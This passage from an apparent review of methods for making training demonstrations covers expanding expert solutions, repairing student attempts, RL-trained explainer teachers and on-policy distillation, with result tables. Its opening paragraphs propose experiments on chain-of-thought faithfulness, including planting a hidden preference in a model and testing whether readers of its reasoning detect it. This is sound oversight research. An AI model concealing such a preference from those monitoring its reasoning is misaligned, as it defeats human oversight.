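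Research still lacks a hint test on one model before and after different kinds of training. Researchers could start with a model that already writes short chains and train four copies on the same problems. One copy would learn from a teacher's complete traces, one from the same traces with selected inferences removed, one from the model's own correct chains, and one through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers would then plant several kinds of hint, some obvious and some hidden in data, and change single steps to see whether the answer changed accordingly. They would compare the copies on problems that none of them could solve without a chain. Otherwise, a copy that had lost the ability to answer directly might seem to rely more on its chain.

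If both copies trained on the teacher's traces became less faithful than the starting model, but the copy trained on its own chains did not, the cause would be imitating another model's words. If only the copy trained on traces with missing inferences became less faithful, the cause would be the omitted steps, and restoring them would make the student easier to oversee as well as more accurate. To test something closer to bad intent, the researchers could first train the starting model to have a hidden preference, such as favouring one company's products, and measure how often a reader of each copy's chains detects it.

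## Which ways of making demonstrations work?

Developers can improve demonstrations by going back to the experts, having a model rewrite the solutions they already have, training a teacher to explain, or correcting the student while it works. Researchers have tried all four, but few compared the result with plain fine-tuning on the same problems, so it's hard to rank the methods by their reported gains.

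### Inferring an expert's rules from behaviour

Interviews in the style of cognitive task analysis are slow, and they still depend on what experts can put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to skip the interview. They used tutoring conversations in which a pupil in grades one to five makes a maths mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process, which it described in eight steps.

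They compared these steps with the experts' own account, a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. They recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave each one kind of guidance or none, and had them reply to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o rated every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The last column shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored on average than the novices' replies.

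| Guidance | People kept in the analysis | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's rules, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's rules from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' own account | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's rules from the conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices given the eight steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts than novices given the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. That figure averages the ratings for caring and usefulness. The difference was 0.82 points for caring and was not significant for usefulness. One of the eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' account, encouragement is only one option in a list of ten. GPT-4o may have picked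 up a habit the experts didn't think to mention, or it may just have written an instruction that is easier to follow.

GPT-4o also graded replies that followed its own rules. As a check, the researchers had xAI's Grok rescore the replies, which gave similar results, and asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample. The tutors' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o was more reliable at grading caring, the quality that improved. The researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more. The comparison with unguided novices is also slightly unfair, because the attention check asked about the guidance and so removed more people from the groups that received it.

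When Cho and colleagues put the inferred rules in GPT-4o's prompt, its replies scored 0.25 points higher than with the experts' account. General advice from a college tutoring website did about as well overall as the rules, though the rules led to more useful replies. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from rules it had inferred itself. Developers could also add inferred rules to training data as notes on an expert's decisions, but this study tested them only in prompts.

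### Letting the student expand the expert's solution

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) have the student itself fill the gaps in an expert's solution. They put the solution in the prompt of a frozen copy of the student. The copy then rewrites the solution in more detail, as if working it out for the first time.

For models that already reason at length, the two versions write the trace together. The student proposes each token without seeing the solution. The token stays if the informed copy gives it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise the informed copy chooses the token. In the last-digit problem, the student might write 7, 9, 3, 1 without any tokens being replaced and then propose "repeat every 6". The informed copy, which has the expert's 4 in its prompt, would give the 6 a low probability and probably write 4 instead.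 The trace therefore stays mostly in the student's own words but follows the expert's solution.

The informed copy can still cheat by forcing a calculation to reach a number it already has. To discourage the student from learning this, the researchers add a second frozen copy, whose prompt contains only a list of the solution's results, such as 4, 506, 2 and 9. That copy tends to jump from one result to the next. The student then trains on the expanded traces with

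loss = Σ [KL(student, informed copy) − 0.1 × KL(student, shortcut copy)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. The first term pulls the student towards the copy with the full solution. The second pushes it, more weakly, away from the copy that has only the results.

The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 417 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions came from an online community, and the expanded versions were about four times as long.

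| Test | One attempt: before | One attempt: after | Any of 128 attempts: before | Any of 128 attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The student's accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, but it could solve more problems when given many attempts. This is useful only when something can pick out the correct attempt. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions made the student worse than before training, and so did fine-tuning on rationalisations written from the final answer alone. The gain over plain fine-tuning is therefore larger than it appears in the table.

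On BeyondAIME's 100 problems, matching the informed copy alone raised the 128-attempt score from 41% to 44%, and adding the shortcut copy raised it to 46%. The second gain is two problems, so most of the benefit seems to come from the expanded solutions and the informed copy's probabilities.

Mendes and colleagues also trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 669 olympiad proofs by a coach of the US team, using only the first 256 tokens of each proof's expanded trace. Afterwards the models matched their earlier 128-attempt scores with about half as many tokens. Training on traces from a far larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, worked about as well. At the longest reasoning limit, it led to a score of 55%, compared with 49% for training on the coach's expanded proofs. At the shortest limit, the scores were 15% and 18%.

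Llama 3.1 8B scored 24% on BeyondAIME both before and after training. A student model has to be able to derive the missing steps from the expert's outline, and Llama was probably too weak to do that for such hard problems.

### Repairing the student's own attempts

Another approach starts from what the student wrote. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version called ReDiST on questions that require linking facts from several supplied passages. The student attempts each question four times. If the best attempt has the right answer, a larger model tidies the reasoning and spells out the links between facts. If not, the larger model also receives the correct answer and repairs the attempt. A frozen copy of the student then reads each version, and the researchers keep the one that leads the copy to give the correct answer the highest probability.

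The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the MuSiQue question set and tested it on new questions from that set and two others. They also tested the method with parts removed.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Student's correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Best attempts, unedited | 55.2% | 57.7% | 55.0% |
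| Rewritten without the student's attempt | 55.4% | 48.3% | 57.0% |
| Edited, but failed attempts not repaired | 57.7% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| Full method | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

The full method beats answers alone by 2 points on MuSiQue and by 21 and 14 points on the other two sets, so a developer who tested only on MuSiQue would conclude that answers alone are nearly as good. Starting from the student's attempt also made a large difference. When the larger model wrote the reasoning from scratch, with the same passages and access to answers, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 20 points.

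That is good support for the view that demonstrations should fit the learner, though a larger model did the editing and will have added some of its own knowledge. The advantage also varies between students. For Qwen3-4B, choosing the most probable of the student's unedited attempts gave 63.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 63.0% for ReDiST.

### Training a teacher to explain

A model trained to solve problems isn't necessarily good at explaining them. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train the teacher for the second task. It receives a question with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Reinforcement learning then favours explanations with a high reward:

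reward = understanding − λ × surprise

To measure understanding, the researchers show a student model the question and the explanation, and record the log-probability it gives to each token of the solution. They add the average of these to a weighted minimum, so that one very unlikely token lowers the score even if the rest are easy to predict. To measure surprise, they compare the teacher's and student's probabilities at each token of the explanation. The teacher has the solution, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. They add the average of these comparisons to a weighted maximum. The constant λ sets the weight given to surprise.

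If an explanation of the last-digit problem began with "The answer is 9", the student would easily predict the solution, so understanding would be high. But surprise would also be high, because a student that has only the question gives 9 a much lower probability than the teacher does. An explanation that lists 7, 9, 3, 1 first would have high understanding and low surprise.

The researchers compared explanations from the teacher, which had 7 billion parameters, with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly 100 times larger. Another model had cleaned up the DeepSeek-R1 traces, and both sets covered the same problems. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA-Diamond.

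| Student | Problems | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's traces | Trained teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better in every comparison, even with a student more than four times its size. Its lead on the full set is modest, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there adds 1.1 points to the average. The researchers didn't fine-tune a student on the bare solutions, so the table can't show how much adding explanations helps.

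Choosing the best of several explanations may achieve much of this with less compute. Before any reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' accuracy correlated with rank at over 0.89. Training on the top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement that training on DeepSeek-R1's traces did. A developer could therefore generate several explanations with an ordinary model and keep the one with the highest reward.

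### Correcting the student as it works

On-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger, has the teacher rate each token of the student's own solution:

rating = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student writes "repeat every 6", giving the 6 a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives that 6 a probability of 0.01, the rating is −3.9 and training makes the 6 less likely. A 4 that the student wrote with probability 0.25 and the teacher gives a probability of 0.98 is rated +1.4. In DAgger, the expert says what it would have done instead, but this basic form of on-policy distillation only rates what the student wrote, so it can't introduce a step the student never tries.

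It also needs a teacher that gives good advice partway through someone else's work. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, measured how well a 4-billion-parameter teacher could complete a 1.7-billion-parameter student's unfinished attempts. They compared the original teacher with two retrained versions, one trained to solve whole problems and the other to continue the student's attempts. They used correct answers only to reward the teachers and never showed the teachers those answers.

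Each teacher then trained a student in two ways. In one, the teacher only rated the student's tokens. In the other, it could also take over for a short passage when the teacher was about to write a word of reflection, such as "wait", that wasn't among the student's five most likely next tokens. The figures are averages over eight maths tests, on which the student scored 22.51% before training.

| Teacher | Solving alone | Finishing student's attempts | Student: ratings only | Student: ratings and takeovers |
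|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| Practised on whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Practised on student's attempts | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Making the teacher better at solving problems did not help its student. Having the teacher practice on the student's attempts added about 2 points over that, and takeovers added 5 to 6 points regardless of the teacher. Takeovers are short demonstrations placed where the student has missed a chance to reconsider, which may be why they help more than better ratings do. The teacher that had practiced on the student's attempts kept its advantage across three training runs and also improved a smaller student. Ma and colleagues did not compare these methods with fine-tuning on fixed traces.

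Showing the teacher the solution, as in on-policy self-distillation, helps it rescue many more failed attempts. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student rescued 37% of its own failed attempts, while a copy of the student that had the solution rescued 77%. The copy rescued 61% when it had only the final answer and 51% when it had only the reasoning.

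A teacher that can rescue a student's attempt may still be unable to pass that ability on. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an artificial task in which a string of bits is correct only if all the bits match. The student flips a fair coin for each bit, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 tries. The teacher knows in advance how the student's string will end and writes that last bit in every position, so it always succeeds. But to the student, the teacher's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position. Imitating the teacher therefore means flipping a fair coin, which the student already does, so it learns nothing.

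Experiments show a milder form of the problem. *DOPD* (2026) reports that giving extra information only to the teacher brought small gains early in training and a decline later. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that the same reference solutions could help or hurt transfer to other problems, depending on which attempts the student trained on.

### Reusing a teacher's old traces

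A teacher trained by reinforcement learning writes a huge number of solutions during training, and developers usually throw them away. These might suit a student better than the finished teacher's solutions, because the teacher was closer to being a novice when it wrote them. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) saved these solutions and trained several small students on them.

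Fine-tuning on a random correct solution to each problem did worse than fine-tuning on fresh solutions from the finished teacher, by 1.95 points in maths and 4.44 in coding. The researchers then chose, for each problem, the solution to which the teacher had given the highest probability. They fine-tuned the student first on problems the teacher had always solved, then trained it to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one on problems the teacher had solved only sometimes. With these changes, the student scored 0.37 points lower in maths than with fresh solutions, and 0.89 points higher in coding.

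Old traces can therefore replace new ones, which saves the tokens needed to generate them (58 million for one maths teacher). Nothing in the results suggests that old traces teach better. But Tiwari and colleagues mixed solutions from all stages of the teacher's training, so they didn't test whether early ones suit weak students. They also ran each setting only once.

### What the methods cost and gain

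| Method | What it restores | What it requires | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules inferred from behaviour | Unspoken habits and decisions | Records of expert decisions | Experts' own account, for human novices | 0.52 points out of 10 |
| Expanded solutions | Skipped steps, in the student's words | Expert solutions and a capable student | Untrained student, 128 attempts | +4 to +12 points |
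| Repaired attempts | Links between facts | A larger model and known answers | Fine-tuning on answers alone | +2 points on similar questions, +14 and +21 on others |
| Trained explainer | A path from question to solution | Reinforcement learning for a small teacher | DeepSeek-R1's traces, 17,000 problems | +2 to +3 points |
| Prepared teacher with takeovers | Recovery from the student's own mistakes | A teacher running throughout training | On-policy distillation with ratings only | +8 points |
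| Saved traces | Nothing extra | Access to the teacher's training run | Fresh traces from the same teacher | −0.4 in maths, +0.9 in coding |

The results in the last column come from different tests, students and starting points, so a larger number doesn't mean a better method. The most direct comparisons with plain fine-tuning come from two editing methods. CoT-Bridge, which fills gaps, gained up to 5.9 points over the unedited text, and CARD, which removes failed steps, gained up to 2.4.

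For a developer who already has expert solutions, expansion is probably the best place to start. Writing new solutions to very hard problems can cost over $1,000 each, according to an estimate that Mendes and colleagues cite. Once the expanded traces exist, a training pass through the smaller of Mendes and colleagues' sets takes about six minutes on one high-end chip. On-policy distillation takes more computing because the student has to keep writing new solutions for the teacher to rate.

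### Why showing the answer doesn't always do harm

Several of these methods give the writer the answer, though students lost up to 30 points on MATH-500 after training on chains written that way. Lee and colleagues traced most of the harm to the instruction to reach the given answer. One difference is that the prompt for expanding solutions tells the writer to show everything from scratch and forbids taking any intermediate result as given.

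The methods also differ in whether they check the text against a student that doesn't have the answer. The explainer loses reward for any token to which such a student would give low probability, and in joint writing the student proposes every token. ReDiST's check is weaker, because its reader would also succeed if the trace simply stated the answer. This may do little harm because ReDiST's answers can be found in the supplied passages, so the student has less to derive. Lee and colleagues likewise found no clear harm on multiple-choice tests.

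The information given to the writer also matters, but the evidence conflicts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. In the work on expanding expert solutions, however, the final answer alone led to harmful rationalisations, while a full solution helped. Full solutions did great harm in the experiments of Kim, Luo and colleagues, where the student was a reasoning model that lost its habit of expressing doubt. Mendes and colleagues saw a similar drop in self-corrections when their reasoning models rewrote solutions directly, which was one reason they introduced joint writing. Their other student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wasn't a reasoning model and had less of this habit to lose.

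Finally, the studies compare demonstrations with different alternatives. Lee and colleagues chose problems the model could solve unaided, so it had good chains of its own for comparison. The expanded solutions covered problems the model had failed 32 times, where even a flawed demonstration may be better than none.

### Checks before training

Someone building a dataset could work through these steps in order.

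1. Test the student before training, with one attempt and with many. Without this baseline, a method that does the least damage can look like an improvement.
2. Where the student sometimes succeeds, keep its own correct solutions, written without the answer.
3. Where it always fails, have it expand an expert's solution. Read a sample to see whether it derives the missing steps or just asserts them. If it can't derive them, use a stronger writer or easier problems.
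4. If the writer had the answer, count how often the answer appears in the first fifth of the text, and compare this with text written without it. From this difference alone, Lee and colleagues predicted that one model would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6.
5. Train small pilot students on the original and the edited demonstrations, with the same number of updates and more than one random seed. Include problems from a different source, since ReDiST's advantage was much larger there.
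6. If the student still goes wrong partway through its solutions, try on-policy distillation. First check that the teacher can finish the student's half-written attempts, because a high score on whole problems doesn't guarantee that.
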